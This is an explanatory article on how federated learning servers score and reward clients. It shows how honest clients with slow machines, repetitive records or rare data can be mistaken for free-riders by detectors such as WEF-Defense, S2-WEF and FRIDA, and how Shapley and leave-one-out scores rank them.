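# Free-rider problems in federated learning incentive schemes when clients' updates vary in quality

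## How federated learning works and how clients are rewarded

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave the people or organisations holding them. Phones can improve a shared keyboard-prediction model without uploading what their owners type, and hospitals can train a shared diagnostic model without pooling patient records. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, where they called the participating devices clients and the coordinating computer the server. A client today may be a phone, a hospital or a bank.

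Taking part uses a client's computing power and bandwidth and carries some privacy risk. Many proposed systems therefore reward clients, with money or in kind, according to how much each one helped. The server has to estimate this help using only the model changes that clients send back, without access to their data. Some of those changes may come from free-riders, clients that collect the model or the reward while doing little or no real training. The server can mistakenly reward a client that has nothing to offer, or treat a hospital with unusual and valuable cases as a free-rider and withhold its reward.

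### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the server sends the current global model, a long list of numbers called parameters, to some of the clients, often chosen at random. Each client trains the model on its own data in a series of local steps. In each step, it measures the model's error on a small batch of examples and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, then moves on to the next batch. The client sends back its local update, which is the difference between the parameters it received and the parameters it ended with. The server combines the updates into a new global model, a process called aggregation, and the next round begins.

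McMahan and colleagues proposed the aggregation rule that most later work takes as its starting point, federated averaging or FedAvg. When all $K$ clients take part, the rule is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}$ is the new global model, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model that client $k$ reached by training on its own data, $n_k$ is the number of examples client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total over all clients. (Averaging the updates and adding the result to the old model comes to the same thing, since the weights sum to one.)

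Suppose ten hospitals train a model together. Nine of them hold 10,000 records each, drawn from much the same population. The tenth holds 500 records, all of a rare disease that the others never see. FedAvg gives each of the nine a weight of about 11 per cent and the tenth about half of one per cent. Nobody checks the record counts behind these weights. Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* that each client reports its own count, $n_k$, and has a reason to inflate it once money depends on it.

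Where clients receive a reward, each round has two more stages, in which the server measures each client's contribution and then distributes rewards accordingly. *An Exploratory Analysis on Users' Contributions in Federated Learning* (Huang, Talbi and colleagues, 2020) describes a cycle in which the server selects clients, the clients train, and the server aggregates their updates and rewards them according to their contributions. The cycle repeats until the model is good enough. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) describes separate components for evaluating the updates, converting each evaluation into a reward amount, and distributing the rewards, along with a record of each client's reputation for use in later rounds.

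### From score to reward

Huang and colleagues also formally define an incentive scheme as a set of possible rewards and three functions. The function $c$ gives each client a contribution score, $r$ maps a score to a reward, and $v$ gives the reward's value. The only condition is that a higher score never earns a less valuable reward: if $x > y$, then $v(r(x)) \geq v(r(y))$.

This condition ties the reward to the score but does not tie the score to what the client did, so a scheme that assigned scores at random would satisfy it. Whether a scheme is fair therefore depends almost entirely on $c$, though the choice of $r$ can reduce or increase the effect of an error in $c$.

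Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning*, built two schemes that show the role of $r$. Both score each client from 0 to 100 by how closely the direction of its update matches that of the average update. In one scheme, clients with equal computing stakes divide the reward in proportion to their scores. In the other, which keeps the scores private, a client proves cryptographically that its score exceeds a threshold, and everyone who passes gets the same amount. If three clients score 90, 60 and 30, the proportional rule gives them a half, a third and a sixth of the payout. With a threshold of 50, the first two get half each and the last gets nothing. A scoring error of a few points barely changes a client's reward under the proportional rule. Under the threshold rule, the error matters only if the client's score is near the threshold, where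 it can determine whether the client is paid.

Clients can receive several kinds of reward, the most obvious being money. Sendros and colleagues give clients tokens that they can redeem for services but not sell, and the system destroys the tokens once they are redeemed. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya include reputation, which helps a client later if the server prefers clients with a good record. Other designers use the model as the reward and give a better version to clients that contributed more. Selection for future rounds can also be a reward, because a client that the server stops choosing cannot earn anything or influence what the model learns. In an auction, each client names its own price, and Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State (2026) observe in *FedRandom* that the server may then prefer a poor update at a low price to a good one at a high price.

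The server can score a client by relying on what the client reports about its data and effort, testing the update on the server's own data, comparing clients' updates with one another, or estimating how much worse the model would be without the client. A survey table in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) lists drawbacks of such methods: clients can lie in self-reports, similarity measures are vulnerable to attack, leaving one client out ignores how datasets interact, and the Shapley value, which averages a client's marginal contribution over every order in which the clients could join, may take too much computation. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that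 leave-one-out scoring can then become a self-assessment, with each client computing and reporting its own score. Protecting clients' privacy therefore makes it harder to reward them accurately, because the server may have very little information to score them on.

### Two problems called free-riding

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) describes the global model as a non-excludable public good because each client alone bears the cost of the data and computation it contributes, while all clients benefit from the resulting accuracy regardless of their contributions. Each client therefore has an incentive to contribute less once the model is good enough for its own purposes.

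The comparison is good but inexact. A server could in principle refuse the model to clients that do not contribute, and some of the designs that Procaccia and colleagues review match the quality of the model a client receives to the data it supplied. In the ordinary protocol, though, it is difficult to exclude clients because the server has to send them the current model before they do any work. A client chosen in one of the last rounds receives a nearly finished model and can keep it whether or not it trains.

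*Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2021) models organisations that weigh the accuracy they gain against the computation they spend. It calls them free riders if they choose not to train because they care little about accuracy and face high costs. Such a client has to fake an update only where pay or access depends on sending one back. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya list the usual methods: returning the model unchanged, returning it with a little noise added, or subtracting one round's global model from the next and submitting the difference as the client's own update.

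Much of the literature also uses "free-riding" for a problem of measurement. *Rewarding the Heroes* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any case in which participants benefit from the model while contributing "low-quality, redundant, or negligible data". This definition includes clients that have done nothing wrong. In the federation of ten hospitals, each of the nine large ones trains in full and in good faith, but its data is redundant because the other eight already supply everything it knows. A hospital with sloppy record-keeping also fits the definition, however much computing it does.

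If clients shirk because training costs them more than it earns, higher pay for contributors may help. But if the score does not distinguish contributors from non-contributors, higher pay only makes faking more profitable. Better measurement does not help when a client is judged correctly and still finds the reward too small. The two problems are linked, because poor measurement can leave a client that trains honestly with no reward, which gives it a reason to stop.

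An update also does not reveal the client's intent. Huang and colleagues tested three scores in a simulation with four clients, some of them malicious. The malicious clients replaced the correct label on an image with a random wrong one, with a probability between 10 and 100 per cent. An honest client whose staff mislabel a tenth of their images at random would send much the same update as the mildest of these attackers. A score can at best measure the damage, so judging whether the client is an attacker or a free-rider requires evidence from outside the update.

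### How honest updates differ

Label noise, the kind of poor quality in that simulation, means that real examples have wrong labels. Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026), in *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, compared it with label skew, where the labels are right but a client holds only some of the categories. Skew is one form of non-IID data, which is data whose distribution differs from client to client. In their experiments, 100 clients trained image classifiers, with ten clients chosen at random in each round. Skew usually slowed learning and lowered accuracy. Mislabelling did more harm, and in the worst case, where clients systematically shifted seven of the ten categories to the next label, the model failed to learn.

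Tsai and colleagues then excluded the imperfect clients. When a tenth of the clients had skewed data, excluding them made the final model less accurate, though it converged in fewer rounds. When 80 per cent of the clients had mislabelled data, excluding them made the model better. The shares differ too much for a like-for-like comparison, but in these tests a server would do better to keep the skewed clients and drop the mislabelled ones. Tsai and colleagues propose scoring each client by its model's accuracy on the server's own test data, which falls whether the client's data is skewed or mislabelled. They acknowledge that the score cannot distinguish the two. When scores vary widely, they put quality ahead of fairness, which they concede may be the wrong choice if skew is the cause.

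Rarity and redundancy are harder still to assess because they also depend on other clients' data. The small hospital's records are valuable because nobody else has them. If a second hospital with records of the same rare disease joined, each hospital's data would become partly redundant, even though its records had not changed. A server therefore could not detect rarity or redundancy by examining one client at a time, however thoroughly.

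The amount of data seems simpler. Tsai and colleagues confirmed that larger datasets give better accuracy and faster learning, and that below a certain size clients could not support effective learning at all. But the amount of data also affects how many local steps a client takes. If every client goes through its data once per round in batches of 50, a hospital with 10,000 records takes 200 steps and one with 500 takes 10. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, showed that this distorts FedAvg. A client that takes more steps moves further from the starting point and pulls the average towards itself, so that the training in effect pursues a goal in which client $k$ has the weight

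$$\frac{n_k \tau_k}{\sum_j n_j \tau_j}$$

where $\tau_k$ is its number of local steps. Since the steps here grow with the data, size counts twice. Each large hospital has 20 times the small one's records and 400 times its effective weight.

The number of steps a client takes also varies for reasons unrelated to its data. A faster computer completes more steps in a fixed time, and background processes, outages or lack of memory can interrupt a client in some rounds but not others. Wang and colleagues simulated 30 clients taking between 1 and 96 steps, with an average of 30, and found that FedAvg missed the intended solution both when each client's number of steps stayed fixed and when it varied at random. They correct this by dividing each update by its number of steps before averaging. A score based on the raw size of an update has the same weakness, and may misidentify a client with a slow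 machine as a free rider.

Clients also differ in when they are available. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to take part only when charged, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi, and noted that availability may correlate with the data, since speakers of American and British English plug in their phones at different times. *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn* (2026) reports that availability in production systems comes in bursts, with large swings between peak and trough, and that clients with long training times risk interruptions, rejected updates and partial work. Availability affects the model as well as clients' rewards, because clients that are active more often pull the global model towards what suits their own data, according to *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026). An honest client with an unreliable connection therefore has a patchy participation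 record, sends some unfinished updates and returns to a model that has drifted away from its data, and free-rider detectors look for several of these signs.

### What counts as a true contribution

Researchers have no agreed standard for checking whether a client's score is accurate, and one standard in use can rank a client first while another ranks the same client last.

In a simplified version of the ten-hospital example, any one of the nine large hospitals can teach the model on its own to handle every ordinary case. Only the small hospital can teach it the rare disease, and it teaches nothing else. The server tests the model on a set in which 15 per cent of cases involve the rare disease.

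| Yardstick | Each large hospital | Small hospital | Small hospital's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all records | 11.0% | 0.6% | last |
| Accuracy when training alone | 85% | 15% | last |
| Exact Shapley value | 9.4 points | 15 points | first |

Each hospital's Shapley figure is the average accuracy it adds across every possible order of joining. Whichever large hospital joins first adds 85 points and the other eight add nothing, so each averages a ninth of 85. The small hospital adds 15 points wherever it comes in the order, which puts it first, but its rank depends on how common the rare disease is in the test set. If the disease made up 2 per cent of the test set, the small hospital would get 2 points against almost 11 for each of the others, and would be last again. In this example, the ranking changes when rare cases make up a tenth of the test set. Somebody has to decide what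 share they should make up, based on what the model is for.

All three yardsticks appear in work from 2026. Geimer and colleagues follow earlier studies in taking dataset size as the ground truth, and judge their method by how close it comes to each client's share of the data. This is reasonable as long as clients differ mainly in how much data they have. Cheng and colleagues use the exact Shapley value for 16 clients, which required evaluating 65,536 groups and took about five hours. For federations of 100 to 1,000 clients, they estimate it from 10,000 sampled joining orders. Even the exact value is exact only for the server's validation set, the data on which the server tests updates. They assume that this set is trustworthy and representative.

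Ukaye and colleagues compare their score with the accuracy each client reaches by training alone. In one experiment, where clients hold the same number of images but different numbers of categories, the score's correlation with standalone accuracy is 0.97. Scoring by dataset size would have rated all these clients equally. They also argue that their score, unlike one that rewards similarity to the average, can value clients with minority labels or rare features. The correlation is weak support for that claim, because a specialist that trains alone does badly on a general test, so a score that matched standalone accuracy perfectly would rank the small hospital last.

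More computation would not settle the disagreement, because "contribution" can refer to different properties of the model. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) used an approximation of the Shapley value to measure how much each client added to the model's tolerance of noisy data, resistance to inputs designed to fool it, and fairness between demographic groups. The three measures were largely independent of each other, and no client scored highest on all of them.

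It is also an open question whose data should be used to measure a model's accuracy. Procaccia and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten characters on a fixed number of examples from two sources, varying the share from each. The error on the first source's own data fell steadily as more of the examples came from that source. Clients who want a model for their own use will therefore value the same data differently. If each hospital tested the model on its own patients, the nine large hospitals would find the tenth's contribution worthless, and the tenth would find theirs worthless too.

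## Why an honest update can look like a free-rider's

A server may check whether a client trained at all before estimating how much it contributed. It can measure an update's length (how far the client moved the parameters in total), direction (which parameters moved, and which way) and spread (whether the movement covers many of the model's categories or only a few). If the server keeps records, it can also measure how the client's updates vary from round to round. Free-riding can affect all of these measurements, but so can an honest client's slow computer, repetitive records or data on a rare disease.

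### What free-riding leaves behind

Lin, Du and Liu (2019) introduced the problem in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*. They describe a free-rider as a client that makes up its update because it has no suitable data, does not want to expose the data it has, or wants to save computing power. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2021) distinguishes plain free-riders, which return the model unchanged, from disguised ones, which alter the parameters so that what they return looks like an update.

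A plain free-rider sends an update of length zero, which real training almost never produces, and Ukaye and colleagues consider a simple check of the update's size enough to catch it. A disguised free-rider sends numbers that do not come from any data, and the server has to detect them by comparing them with other clients' updates.

How well a server can spot a free-rider by comparing updates depends on how alike the honest clients are. Lin and colleagues simulated 100 clients, one of them a free-rider, training on images of handwritten digits. The honest updates resembled one another when the researchers divided the images at random, but differed when they sorted the images so that most clients held a single digit. They expected a fabricated update to be harder to spot in the second case, but their best detector still caught the crude fabrication they tried. A more common detector, which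 learns to compress and reconstruct updates and flags those it reconstructs badly, failed even when the clients were similar. In one test it reconstructed the free-rider's update better than any honest client's, probably because the made-up numbers varied so little.

Checking the finished model's accuracy may not reveal free-riders either. Fraboni and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions about training, that a federation with plain free-riders converges on average to the model the honest clients would have reached alone. The free-riders make the results vary more between runs, and this variation increases with the amount of data they claim to hold.

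### Honest updates with the same signs

Fraboni and colleagues' model of training also shows why honest updates can be short. Take a single parameter whose current global value is $\theta$, and let $\theta^*$ be the value that best fits a client's own data. After $\tau$ local steps, the client's expected change to the parameter is

$$\left(1 - e^{-\lambda r \tau}\right)(\theta^* - \theta)$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and $r$ describes how steeply the client's error rises away from $\theta^*$. The first factor is the fraction of the distance that the client covers. If $\lambda r$ is 0.05, ten steps cover 39 per cent of it and two steps cover less than 10 per cent. The second factor is the distance itself, which is small if the global model already fits the client's data. A client can therefore send a short update because it did little work, or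 because it worked hard on data from which the model has little left to learn. Late in training the second explanation can apply to almost everyone.

Honest updates can differ in direction and spread, as a small example shows. Suppose a model has six parameters, one for each of three common and three rare diseases, and each local step adds 1 to the parameter of every disease in a hospital's records. Most hospitals treat all three common diseases and take ten steps, so the average update points in the same direction as theirs. The table shows four honest hospitals. Cosine similarity compares the direction of a hospital's update with that of the average. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Entropy measures how evenly an update is spread across diseases. It is 0 if only one disease's parameter changes and about 1.10 if three change equally.

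| Hospital | Local steps | Update | Length | Cosine similarity to average | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | (10, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0) | 17.3 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Slow computer | 2 | (2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0) | 3.5 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Repetitive records | 10 | (10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 10.0 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Rare diseases | 10 | (0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10) | 17.3 | 0.00 | 1.10 |

A server that checks for short updates will flag a hospital with a slow computer, even though its records are as good as anyone's. A check for narrow updates will flag a hospital with repetitive records, which may indeed have little to add. A check for unusual directions will flag a rare-disease hospital first, even though no other participant can supply what it has. A free-rider that disguised its update to resemble the federation's recent average would pass all three checks.

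A narrow update shows only that a single client's data is repetitive. Two ordinary hospitals with interchangeable records would both send the update in the first row.

### Unequal local steps

A client that takes few steps also loses influence over the model. Wang and colleagues showed that FedAvg in effect weights each client by its amount of data times its number of steps. If two clients hold equal amounts of data and take 10 and 2 steps, their effective weights are 5/6 and 1/6 instead of the nominal 1/2 each.

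Wang and colleagues work out exactly where the model ends up in a simple case. Suppose the model has one parameter, whose best value is 0 for the faster client's data and 12 for the slower client's, and each client's error grows with the square of the distance from its best value. The fair compromise is 6. With a small enough learning rate, FedAvg settles at $(10 \times 0 + 2 \times 12)/12 = 2$. Because FedAvg has already discounted most of what the slower client sent, that client looks less useful than its data would justify. This happens even if the server ignores update length and measures how much worse the model does without that client.

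Wang and colleagues' method, FedNova, divides each update by its number of steps, then multiplies the result by the average number of steps, which is 6 here. The faster client's update shrinks to 0.6 of its length and the slower client's triples, so the two again have equal weight. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The 16 clients had very uneven mixes of categories and took between 16 and 408 steps per round. Accuracy rose from 60.7 to 66.3 per cent. When the number of passes through the data also varied at random from round to round, it rose from 64.2 to 73.2 per cent.

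The same division would help a server that scores clients by update length. In the table, the ordinary hospital and the slow one both have an update length of 1.73 per step, so the slow one no longer stands out. But the server has to trust each client either to report its number of steps honestly or to divide its update correctly before sending it. The division also removes evidence of how much work each client did, which is a drawback if the scheme is meant to pay for computing. It doesn't help the hospitals with repetitive records or rare diseases.

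### Tracking which weights move

Some detectors use the course of training as well as its result. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack*, build on the idea that a free-rider can fabricate a plausible final model more easily than a plausible path to it. In their method, WEF-Defense (short for "weight evolving frequency"), each client counts how many local steps move each weight in the model's second-to-last layer by more than the layer's average. Training on real data moves some weights often and others rarely, so honest clients' counts have a recognisable pattern.

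Each client sends its tallies along with its update. The server computes a deviation score from how far the tallies are from other clients' tallies, how similar their pattern is, and how high they are on average. It then flags every client whose score is within 0.05 of the highest.

This rule flags every client whose score is within 0.05 of the highest, so it always flags at least the highest scorer. In a federation of ten honest clients, it would flag at least one of them in every round. Chen and colleagues' detection tests always included free-riders, who made up between 10 and 90 per cent of the clients, and in the settings they plotted, the threshold separated free-riders from honest clients completely. In other settings, an honest client with a slow computer might be mistaken for a free-rider. No tally can exceed the number of local steps, so a client that takes two steps while the others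 take ten will differ from them in both its average tally and its distance from the rest.

Chen and colleagues found that the range of safe thresholds was narrower with non-IID data. They suggest in one passage that some honest clients have extreme data distributions. In another, they suspect that some have poor local data and may contribute little more than free-riders do. The difference matters for pay, since a client with an extreme distribution may be the only source of a rare category. Their experiments do not show which explanation is right.

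A false positive under WEF-Defense harms the honest client. The server builds one model from the updates of clients it trusts and another from the updates of clients it has flagged, and each group receives only its own model. An honest client flagged by itself is in effect training alone. If the server has also flagged real free-riders, the honest client's updates are averaged with their fabricated ones. Chen and colleagues mainly judge a defence by the best accuracy that free-riders can still obtain, which does not count honest clients placed in the wrong group.

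### Clients that stop training

Lin and colleagues assumed that the server keeps no history of clients' updates and that a free-rider free-rides in every round, reasoning that a client with no data can never train. The second assumption suits such a client, but not one that has data and decides to stop using it. Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, calls a client that does this a dynamic free-rider. A company might train honestly at first and stop when its computing budget, priorities or relations with competitors change.

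Such a change of behaviour can defeat WEF-Defense because the method adds up tallies from the first round, so a client's early honest work still counts in its favour. Nakamura had ten clients train honestly for two rounds, and then three of them stopped. He measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged clients that are free-riders with the share of free-riders that the server catches. A perfect score is 1. On handwritten digits, WEF-Defense scored between 0.17 and 0.41, depending on the type of fabrication and how the data was divided, and many free-riders remained undetected to the end.

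Accumulated history can harm honest clients too. If a hospital's computers fail during the first two rounds, its low scores from those rounds still count toward its total after it recovers. Judging each round separately avoids this, but then a client with a long honest record gets no credit for that record in a bad round.

Nakamura's method, S2-WEF, judges each round separately. It also has the server calculate what a client's tallies would look like if the client had merely imitated the global model's recent movement. Each client gets two scores, one for resemblance to this simulated free-rider and one for deviation from the other clients. If the scores separate clearly enough, the server sorts the clients into two groups and treats the group further from the median as suspect. It flags that whole group if at least half its members exceed the threshold on either score.

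With one free-rider among ten clients, S2-WEF had an average F1 score of at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings. The exception, at 0.86, used census records divided unevenly between clients. Nakamura traced the lower score to one of five runs, in which an honest client's tallies happened to resemble the simulated free-rider's. He suggests that the census model's small size may also have made mistakes more likely, because it leaves fewer weights to compare.

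S2-WEF wrongly flagged honest clients more often when no free-rider was present. With a free-rider present, it flagged between 0.6 and 1.9 per cent of honest clients in the two datasets on which Nakamura reported this rate. With no free-rider, it flagged 8.8 per cent on the census data and 9.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, which is close to one honest client per round in a federation of ten. A likely cause is the deviation threshold, which Nakamura adapted from WEF-Defense. The client with the highest deviation always exceeds this threshold, so if the sorting step isolates that client, the vote cannot clear it. That client is usually a free-rider when one is present, but otherwise it has to be an honest client.

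An average rate also does not show how the errors are distributed. Over the 80 rounds of the CIFAR-10 experiment, a rate of 9.7 per cent could mean that the server flagged each of the ten clients about eight times, or that it flagged one client in almost every round and the others hardly ever. If clients were paid by the round, each would lose about a tenth of its income in the first case, but one client would lose nearly all of its income in the second. The second case is more likely if one client's data is permanently unusual.

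The server's operator would have little reason to notice that honest clients were being flagged, because using S2-WEF with no free-riders present lowered average accuracy by less than half a percentage point on both datasets. In Nakamura's method, the server leaves flagged clients out of the aggregation but still sends them the global model. Nakamura says that a suitable incentive scheme has yet to be designed.

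### Testing for traces of training

Another approach borrows techniques that attackers use to extract private information from updates. *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) uses them to look for direct evidence that a client has trained. For two of its four tests, the server sends every client the same 100 labelled examples in each round, which clients train on after their own data. The loss test measures each returned model's error on these examples, which should be lower if the client used them. The cosine test checks whether the update is more closely aligned with these examples than with others the client never saw. Passing either test shows at most that a client trained on the server's examples, not that it has useful data of its own.

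The other two tests estimate the mix of categories in a client's data from its update. The consistency test measures how much this estimate changes from one round to the next. Honest clients' estimates should vary by similar amounts, while a free-rider's may vary more or less. An honest hospital whose patients change with the season could also fail. The diversity test measures how well a blend of the federation's overall mix and a perfectly even mix can reproduce the estimate. A fabricated update does not come from a particular dataset, so the blend tends to fit its estimate well. In principle, this test is easier to pass for clients with unusual data and hardest for the most typical ones, whose real mix is close to the overall mix.

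Recasens and colleagues ran all four tests on eight clients, each with 4,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. One client was a free-rider that imitated the size and variation of honest updates. The researchers compared the tests with simpler checks, including one on update length. The figures are average F1 scores for three ways of dividing the data.

| Test | Same mix for all clients | Moderately different mixes | Very different mixes |
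|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Cosine | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Consistency | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Diversity | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Update length | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

Every test did worse as the clients' data diverged, and when the data differed most, only the diversity test did better than update length. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the diversity test scored 0.98 or higher throughout, so a model with many categories may give the server enough detail to distinguish clients that have real data from those that have none. An F1 score combines missed free-riders and false accusations, so a score of 0.30 could mean that the server missed the free-rider, accused honest clients, or both. Recasens and colleagues stress the importance of not penalising honest clients, but they plot false-positive rates only for a federation of 100 clients with 10 per cent free-riders,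 not for each degree of difference between clients' data.

Their rule for flagging clients suggests what those rates might be. Apart from the cosine test, which judges each client separately, every method flags a client whose score is more than one standard deviation from the mean, in either direction. If seven honest clients have identical scores and one free-rider differs, the free-rider is 2.6 standard deviations from the mean and the others are 0.4 from it, so the rule flags only the free-rider. If all eight are honest and their scores follow a bell curve, about a third of them will fall outside the limit. Some client always lies at or beyond the limit, because the squared distances from the mean average exactly one squared standard deviation. As honest clients' data diverges, their scores spread out, and a free-rider is less likely to be the one that stands out.

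Honest clients can also hide the traces of their training deliberately. Under local differential privacy, a client adds random noise to its training so that the server cannot learn about individual records. Recasens and colleagues tested this with eight clients that all had the same mix of data, one of them a free-rider. The cosine test's F1 score fell to between 0.20 and 0.25, while a server that accused all eight clients would score 0.22. The test flags any client whose update shows no detectable trace of the server's examples, so this result is to be expected if the noise hid the trace for everyone. The diversity test scored at least 0.88 against two of the three kinds of fabrication they tried, but no more than 0.39 against the third.

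### Entropy and repetitive data

The entropy column in the hospital table is a simplified version of the score that Ukaye and colleagues propose. They take the part of an update that concerns the model's final layer, which has one row of numbers for each category, and find the independent directions in which it moves. If $p_j$ is the share of the squared movement in direction $j$, the entropy is

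$$S = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

The formula uses only shares, so the length of the update cancels out. A slow client with varied data can score as well as a fast one if its few steps cover the same categories in the same proportions.

This also makes the score less sensitive to how much data a client has. Ukaye and colleagues' first method, SpectralFed, uses the entropy directly as each client's weight in the aggregation. When CIFAR-10 clients had the same mix of categories but different amounts of data, the correlation between these weights and the accuracy each client reached alone was 0.81. Their second method, SpectralFuse, adds a measure of how closely each category's part of the update agrees with the global update, which raised the correlation to 0.95. SpectralFuse combines the two signals with a Kalman filter, a standard technique for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements,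 and gives more weight to the signal whose ranking of clients is more stable over time. But stable rankings can be inaccurate, and in one run they show, the filter came to favour the less accurate signal. On handwriting divided by its natural sources, which is closer to real use, the correlations were only 0.35 for SpectralFed and 0.40 for SpectralFuse.

Ukaye and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify a free-rider. In each of five experiments, one of five clients had very little data and duplicated it until its dataset matched the average size. The server flagged clients whose scores were far from the median. From the middle of training on, it identified the free-rider with high accuracy. Earlier, it missed some free-riders and occasionally flagged an honest client, probably because the scores had not yet separated.

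Suppose a free-rider trains on 50 photographs, each copied 200 times, and reports a dataset of 10,000. An honest client might have 10,000 photographs from a fixed camera that records almost the same scene all day. Both clients take the same number of steps, and within each dataset the batches are nearly alike. If the camera had produced exactly the free-rider's 50 images, 200 times each, the two datasets would be identical, and no score computed from the updates could distinguish the clients. They would differ only in where the data came from and whether the reported dataset size was honest.

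If the goal is to pay for new information, it is reasonable to give both clients the same low score. But a low score does not prove cheating, so it would be a mistake to exclude the camera's owner or damage its reputation on that basis. The experiment shows that entropy can identify a client with very little distinct data. It does not measure how often the method would flag honest clients with repetitive data as free-riders, because no honest client was given such data.

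A better test of a detector includes an honest client that is easy to mistake for a free-rider. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) does this by placing a free-rider in the same federation as a client that holds rare but informative categories. The server flags only clients whose contribution score is well below average, which protects the rare-data client as long as the score reflects the value of its data. The rule that Recasens and colleagues use would flag that client if its score were unusually high. The study reports that its score separates informative clients from uninformative ones well in this setting. It averages the false-positive rate over several thresholds, so the reported figure may differ from the rate at the one threshold a server would use.

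## How marginal-contribution scores treat clients with rare data

A server can measure a client's marginal contribution by comparing how well the model performs with and without that client, rather than judging its updates by their appearance. A client with rare data should score well because no other client can replace it. In practice, its score depends on which groups of clients the server compares, which examples it tests the model on, and whether it retrains the model for each comparison or approximates the result.

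### Two scores and a three-client example

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ clients, and let $v(S)$ be the performance, on the server's validation set, of the model that the clients in group $S$ would train together. The leave-one-out score of client $i$ is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The Shapley value considers every group that the client could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

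The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before client $i$.

Cheng and colleagues call the Shapley value the canonical solution because it is the only score that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency means clients' scores add up to the whole improvement, $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so the server can divide a fixed budget with nothing left over. Symmetry gives equal scores to two clients that add the same amount to every group. The null-player axiom gives zero to a client that adds nothing to any group. Linearity means if the server measures performance as a weighted sum of two tests, each client's score is the same weighted sum of its scores on the two tests. The axioms determine how to divide $v$ among clients, but not how to measure it.

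Suppose clients A and B hold images of the same common class, and only client M holds images of a rare class. A model trained by a group of clients classifies every image of a class correctly if any member holds that class, and none otherwise. The scores for two test sets are as follows.

| Test set | Score | A | B | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% common, 10% rare | Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
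| 90% common, 10% rare | Shapley | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 50% common, 50% rare | Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50% common, 50% rare | Shapley | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When the test set consists mostly of common cases, A adds 0.90 to accuracy if it joins before B and nothing if it joins after, so its Shapley value is 0.45, and B's is the same. M adds 0.10 whenever it joins. M scores 0.10 under both methods, but it ranks first under leave-one-out and last under the Shapley value because the scores for A and B differ. Leave-one-out gives A and B zero because either can leave without lowering accuracy, even though accuracy would fall by 90 points if both left.

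Leave-one-out would therefore pay two honest clients nothing for supplying most of what the model learned. If a second client with the same rare class as M joined, all four clients would score zero, and the server would pay none of them even though its model was perfect. The Shapley value would give M and the newcomer 0.05 each.

Cheng and colleagues describe a redundant client's marginal contribution as zero. This is true of B when it joins a group that already contains A, but the Shapley value also counts the orders in which B joins before A. Their broad definition of free-riding includes supplying redundant data, so B could be both a free-rider and one of the two highest-paid clients.

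As with the ten hospitals, M's rank depends on the mix of the test set. If rare images make up a share $r$ of it and $k$ clients hold the common class, M's Shapley value is $r$ and each of the others gets $(1-r)/k$. M ranks first when $r$ exceeds $1/(k+1)$, which is one third in this example. Adding more redundant clients improves M's rank by splitting the others' share, but M's own value increases only if rare images make up more of the test set.

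*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) argues that valuing data involves subjective decisions about which properties matter. *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation* adds that many of the decisions behind a Shapley score lie outside the learning task.

Even a test set with the right mix of classes can distort the scores. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, kept the training data fixed and added random noise to the validation examples. With both synthetic data and credit-card records, the Shapley values of individual training examples shrank towards zero, and fewer stayed positive. The experiments used nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an example according to the training examples most like it, so the effect may differ in size for the neural networks common in federated learning. A scheme that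 pays only for positive scores would be more exposed to this effect than one that pays by rank.

### Recombining updates instead of retraining

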